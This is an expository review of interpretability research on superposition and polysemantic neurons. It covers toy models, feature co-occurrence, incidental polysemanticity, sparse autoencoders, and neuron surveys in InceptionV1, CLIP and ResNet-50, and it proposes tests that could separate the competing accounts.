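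The months of the year formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions, with "Christmas" near December. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and PCA applied directly to the month data gives the same circle. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although none of their directions were at right angles. Two dimensions could hardly represent twelve separate words so accurately, so the circle is probably only one component of each month's direction.

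The clearest evidence that overlap helped comes from comparing how well the network reconstructed a word in isolation and in context. The reconstruction of "Beatles" was near zero in isolation, but its R² on real passages was above 0.5. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contained the word, so interference from other words was usually constructive. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU usually filtered out the interference and prevented a false reading.

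Prieto and colleagues also counted how many words needed a nonlinear decoder. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered 522 words, the most frequent ones, with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with a nonlinear decoder. They call the first case linear superposition and the second nonlinear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words presumably did not reach the threshold with either decoder.

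The 522 words in the linear group and the 4,073 in the nonlinear group are classified by which decoder they need, not by whether they share directions with words they often or seldom appear with. A common word with a dimension almost to itself counts as being in linear superposition if its direction overlaps even slightly with another. A word like "Beatles" benefits from its companions but could still fall in the nonlinear group because it also relies on the ReLU.

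### How far co-occurrence explains the geometry

The result also depends on what counts as appearing together. With a window of 20 lines or paragraphs, two words can co-occur even when they are far apart. Prieto and colleagues found that with longer windows, a few principal components summarized the data better and a linear decoder recovered a larger share of the network's output.

They also found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They had trained it to report, at every position, all the words so far. This task requires the network to represent a whole passage at once, whereas an ordinary language model predicts the next token, and many of its features may matter only briefly.

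Two features can also have similar directions without co-occurring often, so counting their co-occurrences may not explain the overlap. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circle that month representations form from the fact that how often two months co-occur depends only on the time between them. Yet when they removed every sentence that contained two months, the circle survived in embeddings of moderate dimension. They prove that this robustness arises when an underlying variable controls the co-occurrence statistics. For months, that variable could be the season, which also affects many other words.

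A circle may also be unrelated to co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so there were no correlations to learn, but the numbers still formed circles. The network had learned sines and cosines that it could use for the addition. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when only the dimensions carrying these values were kept, and to 3% when those dimensions were removed.

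### Stating the regime before counting

The experiments support two different predictions. In a filtering regime, interference is mainly noise, so training keeps features that often co-occur at right angles and lets features that rarely co-occur share directions. In a constructive regime, features that often co-occur share directions because each helps reconstruct the other. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "incidental" interference, as between marine biology and abstract algebra, from "structural" interference, as between days of the week. "Incidental" here means that the features are unrelated and rarely co-occur, not that chance at the start of training put them together.

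Filtering would explain why features that rarely co-occur share a neuron, and constructive interference would explain why features that often co-occur do so. If researchers choose between these regimes after seeing the data, neither result can count against superposition. A fair test therefore requires them to state in advance which regime they expect and why. Shi and colleagues conclude that correlation alone does not determine how features are arranged, because the features' distribution and the training objective also matter.

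Comparing how accurately the network recovers a feature alone and in context could help identify the regime independently. If recovery is more accurate alone, the feature's overlaps are mainly harmful, and it should tend not to overlap with features that often co-occur with it. If context improves recovery, this prediction does not apply to that feature. A single layer may well contain both kinds of feature, as the Wikipedia network did, so an average over the whole layer could hide both patterns.

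The sign of the overlap matters too. Opposite months point in opposite directions in both the circle and the antipodal pairs, but neighboring months have positive overlap in the circle and are at right angles in the antipodal arrangement. A test that ignored the sign would group the positive overlap between neighboring months with the negative overlap between opposite months.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that keeps the relevant quantities separate. Their "effective interference" between two features is

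overlap of directions × frequency of joint activation × average product of strengths when both are active

It is zero for features that never appear together, however much their directions overlap. A positive value means that the two contributions reinforce each other, but according to the paper, this alone does not make the reconstruction more accurate.

They applied the measure to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that estimate features by rewriting a model's activations as a sum of learned directions. The simplest design uses the same normalized weights for reading and writing and has no bias. Training it pushes features that are active together towards right angles to each other. Designs with fewer constraints leave more positive overlap between these features. A researcher who used the simplest design could therefore find the pattern expected of filtering because of the SAE rather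 than the model under study.

### From directions to neurons

The arrangements described so far do not determine which features share a neuron. The hidden layer in these networks has no privileged basis, so rotating all the directions leaves the output and the loss unchanged. Suppose correlated features A1 and A2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and correlated features B1 and B2 have (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first coordinate responds only to A1 and B1, which are independent. After a 45-degree rotation, it responds to all four features, including A1 and A2, which always appear together.

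Elhage and colleagues therefore studied a version with neurons. It applies a ReLU to the hidden layer as well as to the output:

h = ReLU(Wx)

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The coordinates of h are now neurons, so they can be monosemantic or polysemantic. The network had ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. Small networks of this type often reached poor solutions, so each one displayed is the one with the lowest loss out of 1,000 trained.

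When features were present on at least half the inputs, every neuron was monosemantic. When they were present on 20% to 50%, the three most important features each had their own neuron and the next three shared the remaining two neurons, with weights in the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). At 12%, only one monosemantic neuron remained, and at 8% there were none. At 4% or less, the network used the code described earlier, with a pair of neurons for each feature.

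These experiments varied only how often features appeared, not which ones appeared together. The same is true of the network that computes absolute values, in which 100 features shared 40 neurons. The results show that rarer features lead to more polysemantic neurons, but they do not test whether features on the same neuron appear together less often than chance would predict.

Another weakness of the neuron network is that it only has to copy its input, so the hidden ReLU hinders the network without helping it. When Elhage and colleagues allowed a bias in the hidden layer, training made it positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU has no effect. The absolute-value network is a better model in this respect because it needs the ReLU to compute its answer.

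The results for directions may not carry over to neurons even qualitatively. Two features that activate the same neuron always have positive overlap on that neuron, so they cannot point in opposite directions the way anti-correlated features did in the plane. The networks without neurons gave correlated features positive overlap when they had too few dimensions, which would suggest that features on the same neuron often appear together. But if a network identifies each feature by a pair of neurons, features that often appear together can cause more errors if they share a neuron.

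Neurons can also be subject to penalties that don't apply in a layer without a privileged basis. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) considers neurons that must keep their activity above zero while using as little energy as possible. Suppose two quantities each vary between −1 and 1. A neuron for one of them needs a bias of 1, and a neuron for their sum needs a bias of 2 if both can reach −1 together. If their sum never falls below −1, a bias of 1 is enough. In the paper's simplified case, energy depends on the squared biases, so the mixed neuron has an energy of 4 if both quantities can reach −1 together and 1 if their sum never falls below −1, compared with a total of 2 for separate neurons. In this account, whether mixing saves energy depends on which combinations of values never occur, and a correlation or co-occurrence ratio may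 not reveal that.

An experiment on neurons would need to vary how often features co-occur in a layer where the ReLU is useful, and then compare the features on each neuron. The code with ten features on five neurons gives a possible baseline. Each feature shares a neuron with six of the other nine, so if the features formed five correlated pairs and training assigned them at random, about two-thirds of those pairs would share a neuron. Some assignments leave no correlated pair sharing a neuron. Over many training runs, a fraction well below two-thirds would support filtering, and one well above it would support constructive interference.

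## Accounts in which neurons mix features without a shortage of neurons

Two features can also share a neuron because they both happened to be assigned to it at the start of training, even when the layer has more neurons than it needs. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and present it as a second cause that can operate alongside superposition.

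### A model with enough neurons

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report of the same work, describes the mechanism in a small network similar to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The network has n features, m ≥ n hidden neurons and no biases, so its output is ReLU(WWᵀx). Row W_i contains feature i's weights on the m neurons.

Each training input is one-hot, which means that it contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. When feature i is the only one present, these activations are just the weights W_i, so the total loss is

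L = Σ_i [ (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + λ‖W_i‖₁ ]

Here ‖W_i‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of W_i.

The hidden layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative. Only the penalty distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. For example, the vector (1, 0) has a sum of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a sum of 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for features on single neurons.

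The reconstruction is perfect if every W_i has length 1 and no two of them have a positive dot product. Giving each feature its own neuron meets both conditions, and so does the antipodal pair, which puts two features on one neuron with weights 1 and −1. The pair makes no errors because one-hot inputs never contain both features. The penalty is also the same in both cases, so training does not favor separate neurons.

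### How each feature settles on one neuron

Gradient descent changes the weights of feature i at the rate

dW_i/dt = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) W_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j) W_j − λ sign(W_i)

after dropping a constant factor. *Incidental polysemanticity* describes the three terms as forces. Feature benefit lengthens W_i until its length is 1. Interference pushes W_i away from other features that point in similar directions. Regularization pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength λ.

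Feature benefit increases a weight in proportion to its size, while regularization shrinks every weight by the same amount, so large weights grow and small ones shrink. The threshold between them is λ/(1 − ‖W_i‖²). If λ is 0.01 and the squared length of W_i is 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.3 gains 0.03 from feature benefit and loses 0.01 to regularization, so it grows. A weight of 0.05 gains 0.005 and loses 0.01, so it shrinks to zero.

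As small weights disappear and large ones grow, the squared length gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises. When the squared length is 0.95, the threshold is already 0.2. Eventually only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start. The report calls this a winner-take-all dynamic. It estimates that the number of neurons with a nonzero weight for a given feature falls in proportion to 1/(λt)², where t is the training time, and reaches one when t is about 1/λ.

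Interference has little effect early in training. The starting weights are random, so the dot products between features are small, and when neurons outnumber features, the combined effect of these dot products is weaker than feature benefit. Interference becomes important once two features have lost most of their weights and still share a neuron.

### Benign and malign collisions

A collision occurs when two features are strongest on the same neuron at the start of training. If their weights on that neuron have opposite signs, their dot product is negative, the ReLU sets the interference to zero, and both can stay. The report calls this a benign collision.

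If the two weights have the same sign, the collision is malign, and interference shrinks both. With weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the interference on the larger is 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08 and on the smaller 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.1, so the smaller weight shrinks faster. One or both weights soon reach zero, and a feature whose weight reaches zero must be represented by another neuron.

The expected number of polysemantic neurons follows from the number of pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, each pair has a 1/m chance of colliding, and half of all collisions are benign. This gives

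n(n − 1)/(4m) ≈ n²/4m

With 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. When the researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons scaled as n²/m, where n is the number of features and m is the number of neurons. The formula's factor of 1/4 was also fairly accurate.

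That accuracy is a little surprising, because the formula counts pairs, and three features on one neuron can form two benign pairs. With 256 features and 256 neurons, only about 40 neurons should start with strongest weights of both signs. The features that lose malign collisions probably make up the difference. Each neuron has one positive and one negative place, which makes 2m in all. If every feature ends up in its own place at random, both places on a given neuron are full with a probability of about (n/2m)², which gives n²/4m again across m neurons.

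The number of these polysemantic neurons falls slowly as the layer widens. For 256 features, the expected number drops below one only at about 16,000 neurons, 64 times as many as it takes to give each feature its own neuron.

### Noise as a second route

Lecomte and colleagues report that neural noise, as well as an L1 penalty on activations, can cause incidental polysemanticity. Few networks are trained with that penalty, so incidental polysemanticity would matter little in practice if the penalty were its only cause.

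Earlier work gives a reason why noise could have a similar effect. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder with 10,000 hidden neurons on data from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They added random noise to the inputs and trained the network to output the clean versions, with no penalty on the activations. The more noise they added, the fewer neurons were active on each input.

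The ReLU explains much of this. Suppose the noise in a neuron's weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the sum without noise is −0.2, the noise often pushes it above zero, and the average activation is about 0.12. If the sum without noise is −1, the average is about 0.004. Training therefore lowers the biases to keep most neurons' sums well below zero until a strong input arrives. It also makes the neurons' incoming weights less alike, because neurons with similar weights make similar errors.

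Bricken and colleagues suggest that training with noise might reduce polysemanticity. This is compatible with Lecomte and colleagues' finding, because noise can concentrate each feature on fewer neurons, which removes some mixing, without preventing two features from ending up on the same neuron. But Bricken and colleagues added the noise to the input, and they did not count how often two features shared a neuron.

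### Whether co-occurrence would remove the collisions

The main objection to the model is that its features never appear together. A reader who commented on *Incidental polysemanticity* suggested making each feature present independently with some probability, so that features sharing a neuron would sometimes appear together. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would then fall sharply, probably to zero if the features were common enough and training lasted long enough.

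The author who replied agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely co-occur. He expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate most of the time and agreed that an experiment would be useful. The reader said the model should have a setting for how often features co-occur.

The equations suggest that co-occurrence would not easily undo a collision once formed. Suppose two features share a neuron and another neuron is unused. If one feature acquires a small weight ε on the unused neuron, the error on inputs with both features falls in proportion to ε², while the L1 penalty rises in proportion to ε. When ε is small enough, the penalty outweighs the reduction in error, and the weight returns to zero. For the features to end up on separate neurons, either co-occurrence would have to act earlier, while each feature is still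 spread over many neurons, or the randomness of training would have to push the weight past the point where the reduction in error exceeds the penalty. Experiments would be needed to determine how often either happens.

Co-occurrence can even create polysemantic neurons. Two features that always appear together can share a neuron without error if each has a weight of 1/√2. The neuron's activation is then 1.41, while the activations of two separate neurons would add up to 2, so sharing reduces the L1 penalty.

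*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) derives a similar result for sparse autoencoders that can use only a limited number of latents on each input. One of its examples has three features and two latents, both of which can be active at once. A latent that represents features A and B together gives a lower error than a latent for B alone if B appears with A more often than without it. This can happen even if the features are uncorrelated. If A is present on 60% of inputs, independently of B, it is also present on 60% of the inputs that contain B, so the joint latent gives a lower error.

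This shows that pressure towards sparse activations can favor mixing features that often co-occur, although it does not test the reader's prediction, because two latents are too few for three features. Adding co-occurrence to Lecomte and colleagues' model might therefore remove some polysemantic neurons and create others.

### Why low co-occurrence would not identify the cause

If features come to share a neuron purely by chance and nothing later separates them, they should co-occur about as often as comparable features that don't share one. Comparing the two groups would then distinguish incidental polysemanticity from superposition that avoids interference.

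The comparison loses this power if training undoes some collisions between features that co-occur. This is an inference from the model, not a reported result. In the text collection with ten equal topics, a tenth of all feature pairs belong to the same topic, and only these ever co-occur. Same-topic pairs would also make up a tenth of random collisions. If training undid nine in ten of the same-topic collisions and no others, only about 1% of the remaining collisions would be between features from the same topic. Features that shared a neuron would then co-occur much less than other features, as superposition predicts, even though the layer had neurons to spare.

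Superposition and incidental polysemanticity would then produce the same pattern, because in both cases sharing a neuron does harm when features appear together, and training removes some of the harmful cases. A low co-occurrence ratio would be evidence that interference influences which features share a neuron, but it would not show that the network had too few neurons.

The signs of the weights also limit the model, because a benign collision needs negative activations, which a ReLU neuron cannot have. A neuron that fires for both cats and cars corresponds to a *malign* collision, which training breaks up. *Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that its pairs are harmless because of their signs, and suggests that sharing could also be harmless if two features never occur in the same context. An account based on context would depend on low co-occurrence from the start.

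### Equal losses with different neurons

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) had earlier reported polysemantic neurons in layers with enough neurons for every feature, and its features did appear together. The experiment used 512 features, each present independently on one input in 64, so an average input contained eight features and any given pair appeared together on one input in 4,096.

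A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 strengths into 64 numbers. The network passed these numbers through a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons and had to recover the original strengths. The input was too small to hold every feature separately, but the layer had twice as many neurons as it needed.

Jermyn and colleagues activated one feature at a time and recorded how each neuron responded. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total activation. Networks trained with different learning rates, which control the size of each change to the weights, reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic.

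The monosemantic neurons had clearly negative biases, which probably filter out interference from other features. The researchers therefore started training with biases of about −1 and used weight decay to bring them slowly towards zero. They switched the weight decay off for the second half of training so that the networks ended at minima of the ordinary loss. All the networks became highly monosemantic, whatever the learning rate. The starting point and the path of training, rather than the task or the number of neurons, determined how much the neurons mixed features.

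This makes it harder to infer a shortage of neurons from polysemanticity alone, and it shows that neurons can be polysemantic even when features occur together. But most of these neurons responded to most of the 512 features, which is very different from two features sharing one neuron. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain what the neurons did in the most polysemantic networks.

Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of 65 polysemantic neurons. The formula n²/4m gives 64 for n = 512 features and m = 1,024 neurons, but this match is a coincidence, because the size of the group depends on the size of the compressed input and the formula does not. When the input size was 32 or 128 instead of 64, the group had 33 or 130 neurons. The researchers concluded that these neurons together perform a linear calculation that adjusts how confident the network is in its output.

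Jermyn and colleagues also varied how common the features were. The number of monosemantic neurons peaked when each feature appeared on about 3% of inputs. There were almost none when an average input contained about 128 features, twice the number of dimensions in the compressed input. More frequent co-occurrence therefore came with more polysemanticity, the opposite of what the reader had predicted for the other model. The compression is a likely reason, since so many features can't be recovered exactly from 64 numbers.

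An L1 penalty on the activations had nearly the same effect as the negative biases in these networks, making neurons more monosemantic. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, the same penalty leads to collisions, where two features share a neuron by chance. Without the penalty, however, nothing in their model ties features to particular neurons, and every neuron responds slightly to every feature. The penalty removes this general mixing, so that only the collisions remain.

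The same experiments also give some support to the idea that a shortage of neurons matters. When the layer had 256, 384 or 512 neurons, the networks that started with negative biases were more monosemantic and had a slightly higher loss than the others, but their loss was slightly lower when there were more neurons than features. In a second task, which required absolute values, the more monosemantic solutions also had lower losses. Jermyn and colleagues lean weakly towards the view that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. Their results fit a combination of the two causes, in which a shortage makes mixing features useful and the path of training can produce mixing even without one.

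### Features rotated away from the neuron axes

Rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes also makes neurons polysemantic, as in the earlier 45-degree example. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls this the trivial explanation of polysemanticity and notes that it can happen even in a layer with a privileged basis.

A ReLU should discourage such an arrangement, but only weakly if features are sparse. Suppose features A and B have strengths a and b and directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). After the ReLU, the activations of the two neurons are

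first neuron = 0.71 · ReLU(a − b)

second neuron = 0.71 · (a + b)

Dividing the first activation by 0.71 gives an estimate of a. Subtracting the first activation from the second and dividing by 0.71 gives an estimate of b. Both estimates are exact when only one feature is present. When A and B are both present, the total squared error is 2·min(a, b)².

This is the same error that an antipodal pair makes in a single dimension, so the expected loss is again q/3, where q is the probability that both features are present. For independent features that each appear on 1% of inputs, realigning them with the neurons would lower the loss by only about 0.00003. Other influences on training could easily outweigh such a small reduction. The reduction is larger for features that often appear together, so training should realign those first. The features that remain mixed would again be ones that rarely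 co-occur.

If both neurons have a bias large enough to keep them above zero, the ReLU changes nothing, and the features can be rotated in any way without hurting performance. The co-occurrence ratio would then not affect which features share a neuron. However, such a layer is only linear, and most neurons in a trained network are unlikely to be used this way.

Some calculations require mixed neurons. The product of two numbers can be written as

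xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

so a layer of two neurons that square their inputs can compute it exactly. Both neurons respond to x and to y, and there are as many neurons as inputs. Someone who regarded x + y and x − y as the features would call the same neurons monosemantic.

Rotation does not easily explain a neuron that responds only to two or three things, and strongly to each. A random rotation of a thousand features would give each neuron a weight of about 0.03 on every feature. The rotation would have to mix the cat and car directions and leave the others in place to produce a neuron that responds only to cats and cars.

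### Redundancy that protects against noise

The second explanation in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* is noise during training. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons at each step. A feature that depends on one neuron disappears whenever that neuron is off, so training may spread each feature over several neurons, which the review suggests encourages polysemanticity.

A feature can be spread across several neurons without any neuron mixing features. If each feature had two neurons of its own, it would survive the loss of either one, and every neuron would be monosemantic. Seven features would need 14 neurons.

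A code with shared neurons needs only seven. Let each feature activate four of the seven neurons, chosen so that any two features have exactly two neurons in common:

- A: neurons 4, 5, 6, 7
- B: neurons 2, 3, 6, 7
- C: neurons 2, 3, 4, 5
- D: neurons 1, 3, 5, 7
- E: neurons 1, 3, 4, 6
- F: neurons 1, 2, 5, 6
- G: neurons 1, 2, 4, 7

A later layer reads a feature by adding the activations of that feature's four neurons, subtracting 2 and applying a ReLU. If A alone is present at strength 1, its sum is 4 and every other feature's sum is 2, so only A gives a positive reading. If any one of A's neurons fails, A's sum is 3 and no other sum exceeds 2, so the network still identifies A correctly, even though each neuron responds to four different features.

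This layer has as many neurons as features, so it is short of neurons only when the features' backups are counted too. A layer of 14 neurons would not need the code. Redundancy should therefore produce less mixing in wider layers, but the mixing should continue past the width at which each feature could have its own neuron.

Features that appear together cause errors in this code as well. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the sum for each of the other five features is 4, the same as if that feature were present alone. Every pair of features in the example shares the same number of neurons, so the network cannot reduce these errors by choosing which features share neurons. In a layer where only some features share neurons, the network with the lowest loss would again tend to use separate neurons for features that often appear together.

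### Predictions that could separate the accounts

All of these accounts can produce neurons whose features rarely co-occur. They differ more clearly from superposition in how many features the layer holds. Shi and colleagues define a layer's packing degree as the number of features that a given type of decoder can recover to within a stated error, divided by the layer's dimension. Superposition requires a packing degree above 1. The seven-neuron code and the rotated pair both have a packing degree of exactly 1, and the networks of Lecomte and colleagues never exceed 1.

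Retraining the network from a different random seed, which changes its starting weights, can also help test whether features share neurons by chance. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, a given pair of features shares a neuron with a probability of about 1/(2m), where m is the number of neurons. With 256 features and 256 neurons, about 64 pairs would share a neuron in each run, but on average only about 0.12 would do so in both of two runs. Finding many of the same pairs in both runs would therefore be strong evidence against chance. Superposition could also produce few repeats, because a rare feature may have thousands of partners that are almost equally good, so a low number wouldn't be evidence against it.

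*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that, once a network is trained, two features that share a neuron might be separated by duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing to train. The hope is that each copy would take over one feature. Even if this worked, it would not show why the neuron mixed the features, because an extra neuron would also help a layer that had too few.

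The table gives each account's predictions, some of which are inferences from the small examples above. Its co-occurrence column compares how often features occur together when they share a neuron and when they do not, for equally frequent features in the same layer.

| Account | Wider layer | New random seed | Co-occurrence ratio | Recoverable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Less mixing once there are enough neurons, unless the layer takes in more features | Pairs may change, but strong correlations make some arrangements recur | Few high ratios if interference is mainly noise; many if overlap helps reconstruction | More than the number of neurons |
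| Incidental polysemanticity | Mixed neurons fall in proportion to 1/m and persist well beyond one neuron per feature | Almost all pairs change | No difference if collisions are permanent; few high ratios if co-occurrence breaks them up | No more than the number of neurons |
| Rotated orthogonal features | No clear change, since extra neurons do not align the features | The rotation changes unless the task requires a particular one | No difference if the ReLU never clips; few high ratios if it does | No more than the number of neurons |
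| Redundancy against noise | Less mixing once every feature can have its own backups | Many equally good codes, so pairs change | Probably few high ratios, since joint occurrences cause misreadings | No more than the number of neurons |

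## Surveys of neurons in vision and language models

Every serious attempt to interpret neurons in full-sized image or text models has found polysemantic ones, according to the LessWrong essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Researchers have examined neurons by hand, asked language models to describe them, and scored whole layers automatically. This work shows which meanings share a neuron, but the main surveys did not count how often those meanings appear in the same input. Any claim in these surveys that the meanings rarely appear together is an assumption.

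### The cat and car neuron

To show that neuron 55 in mixed4e is polysemantic, researchers had to rule out a visual property that cats and cars share. Such properties explain other odd neurons in InceptionV1. Unit 143 in the earlier layer mixed4a looked at first like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* generated a more varied set of images for the unit, and some had no eyes, which suggested that it responded to fur. Photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and color similar to dog fur.

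Neuron 55 is also in the layer mixed4e. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, neurons in this layer that respond to several concepts usually respond to things that look alike. One responds to satellite dishes and sombreros, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments.

The researchers compared generated images with photographs that activated neuron 55. A photograph may contain things that merely accompany what the neuron detects. The generated images are better evidence of what causes the neuron to activate, because the procedure that makes them changes an image only in ways that raise the neuron's activation.

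Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, concluded that the neuron responds to "cat or car". They rejected the explanation that cat eyes and car lights look similar to the network, because the generated images included a coherent cat head with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. If a pair of shiny round shapes were enough to activate the neuron, the procedure would probably not have added whiskers.

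This is good evidence, though weaker than the evidence for some other neurons. *Feature Visualization* warns that the term that makes the generated images differ from one another can introduce unrelated details, including eyes. Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors in several other ways, but their case for neuron 55 rests mainly on generated images. Showing the network separate images of headlights, cat eyes, whiskers and chrome would test the shared-shape explanation more directly.

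The evidence that the car feature is spread over dog neurons comes from the weights between mixed4c and the next layer, mixed4d. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* independently reports that neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts start to appear in mixed4d.

The weights show where the car signal goes, but not how often cars and dogs appear in the same photograph. Olah and colleagues assumed that this was rare. They also did not measure how well a later layer recovers the dog feature when a car is present. Pasting cars into photographs of dogs and checking whether the network still recognizes the breed would measure how much harm interference does when both are present.

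### Fifty neurons in CLIP

To estimate how common polysemantic neurons are, Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. They judged 38 of the neurons (76%) interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another nine (18%) were polysemantic with interpretable facets, and the researchers could not interpret the other three (6%). Calculated the same way, the interval for the polysemantic share is about 7% to 29%.

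The researchers made these judgments themselves. In their survey of the layer, they looked at generated images, the dataset images that activated each neuron most, and the English words that activated it most when shown as images of text.

Goh and colleagues' "interpretable" category includes neurons that also respond, more weakly, to associated things. For example, a neuron for Barack Obama also responds to Michelle Obama, and a neuron for morning also responds to pictures of breakfast. They compare these neurons to topics. Someone who counted morning and breakfast as separate features would call the morning neuron polysemantic, and those two features presumably often appear together.

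CLIP also represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of neurons that are often related in meaning. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also fires, more weakly, for Mike Pence and helps represent him. This resembles constructive interference more than an arrangement that separates features that often occur together. So whether the CLIP survey supports the prediction about rare co-occurrence depends partly on how finely one divides features.

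Goh and colleagues also describe "suspicious links" between the meanings of some of CLIP's polysemantic neurons. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have similar spellings. The researchers suggest that it may be left over from a stage of training when the model could not yet tell the words apart. They also consider that the links may be coincidental or may help the model pack features more efficiently. If the neuron is a leftover, the similarity of the words determined which features it mixed, and how often they appeared together may not have mattered.

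Goh and colleagues used a method that could be adapted to measure co-occurrence. They collected about 650 images that activated the Trump neuron to different degrees and labeled them by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Labeling images for two features would show how often both are present when a neuron fires. A co-occurrence ratio would also require a sample of images chosen without regard to the neuron, because a neuron that adds the contributions of two features responds most strongly when both are present.

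### A polysemanticity score for ResNet-50

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) replaced human judgment with an automatic score. They scored channels in the last two stages (layer3 and layer4) of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. A channel is a detector that the network applies at every position in the image. The test images came from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes.

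For each channel, the method finds the 50 image patches with the highest activations. CLIP turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, and an algorithm divides the patches into between two and five clusters. The Polysemanticity Index combines three scores:

- **Separation (S)** compares a patch's average distance *a* from its own cluster with its average distance *b* from the nearest other cluster. The score is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b).
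- **Class alignment (Q)** measures how well the clusters match the labels of the images. It is 1 if each cluster corresponds to exactly one class and 0 if clusters and classes are independent.
- **Distinctness (D)** measures how clearly each cluster matches one of 1,602 short text descriptions. It is the difference between the best and second-best match, averaged over the clusters.

Clusters can appear by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compared each of the three scores with 20 scores from randomized data. They converted each difference into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance, and multiplied the three numbers to get the index. A channel at chance level on all three scores has an index of 0.125.

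The index separated real channels from randomized ones with a reported AUROC of 0.987 in layer4 and 0.940 in layer3. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a randomly chosen randomized one. In layer4, the separate AUROCs were 1.000 for S, 0.934 for Q and 0.874 for D. The median index in layer4 was higher than the index of three-quarters of the channels in layer3.

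A high AUROC means the patches have more structure than the randomized data, but it does not measure the proportion of channels that are polysemantic. The figure for S is also hard to reconcile with the randomization Gupta and Kumar describe, which rotates all 50 points together. Rotation does not change the distances between points, so it preserves the clusters and S should stay almost the same.

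D does not compare the clusters with each other, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" could get a high score. The ranking of channels also depends heavily on the settings. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.42, and D scores from two different text encoders correlated at 0.21.

The index Q is biased toward channels whose features come from differently labeled images. Suppose a channel responds to cat faces and car fronts, and its patches form one cluster of each. If all the cat patches come from images labeled "cat" and all the car patches from images labeled "car", Q is 1. For a channel that responds to cat faces and cat legs, with both clusters from images labeled "cat", Q is 0. A finding that features on high-scoring channels rarely appear together would therefore be partly a result of selecting channels by Q.

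The same bias could also explain the difference between the layers. Gupta and Kumar attribute the difference to deeper layers packing complex concepts into fewer neurons, with superposition as one way of doing so. But they also report that high-scoring channels in layer3 tend to respond to textures and simple patterns found in many classes, while those in layer4 tend to respond to objects and their parts. Clusters of object parts match class labels better, which would raise Q even if channels in both layers mixed the same number of features.

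For ten high-scoring channels in layer4, Gupta and Kumar also replaced the patch that most activated the channel with other patches. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's usual range, but a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it. The drop is unexpected if the channel responds strongly to both kinds of patch wherever they appear. The response may also depend on the surrounding image, in which case the channel does not simply detect one kind of patch or the other.

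They did not measure how often a channel's features appear together. In their main example, channel 1680, the patches split 54 to 46 between column-like vertical structures and foliage, which could easily appear together in a photograph of a building in a park.

### One labeled object per picture

Each ImageNet photograph has one label and usually shows one main object, so features of different classes, such as cats and cars, rarely appear together. A neuron that responds to several classes would therefore usually combine rarely co-occurring features even if the network assigned features to neurons at random. These surveys thus don't show that networks tend to put such features in the same neuron more often than chance would.

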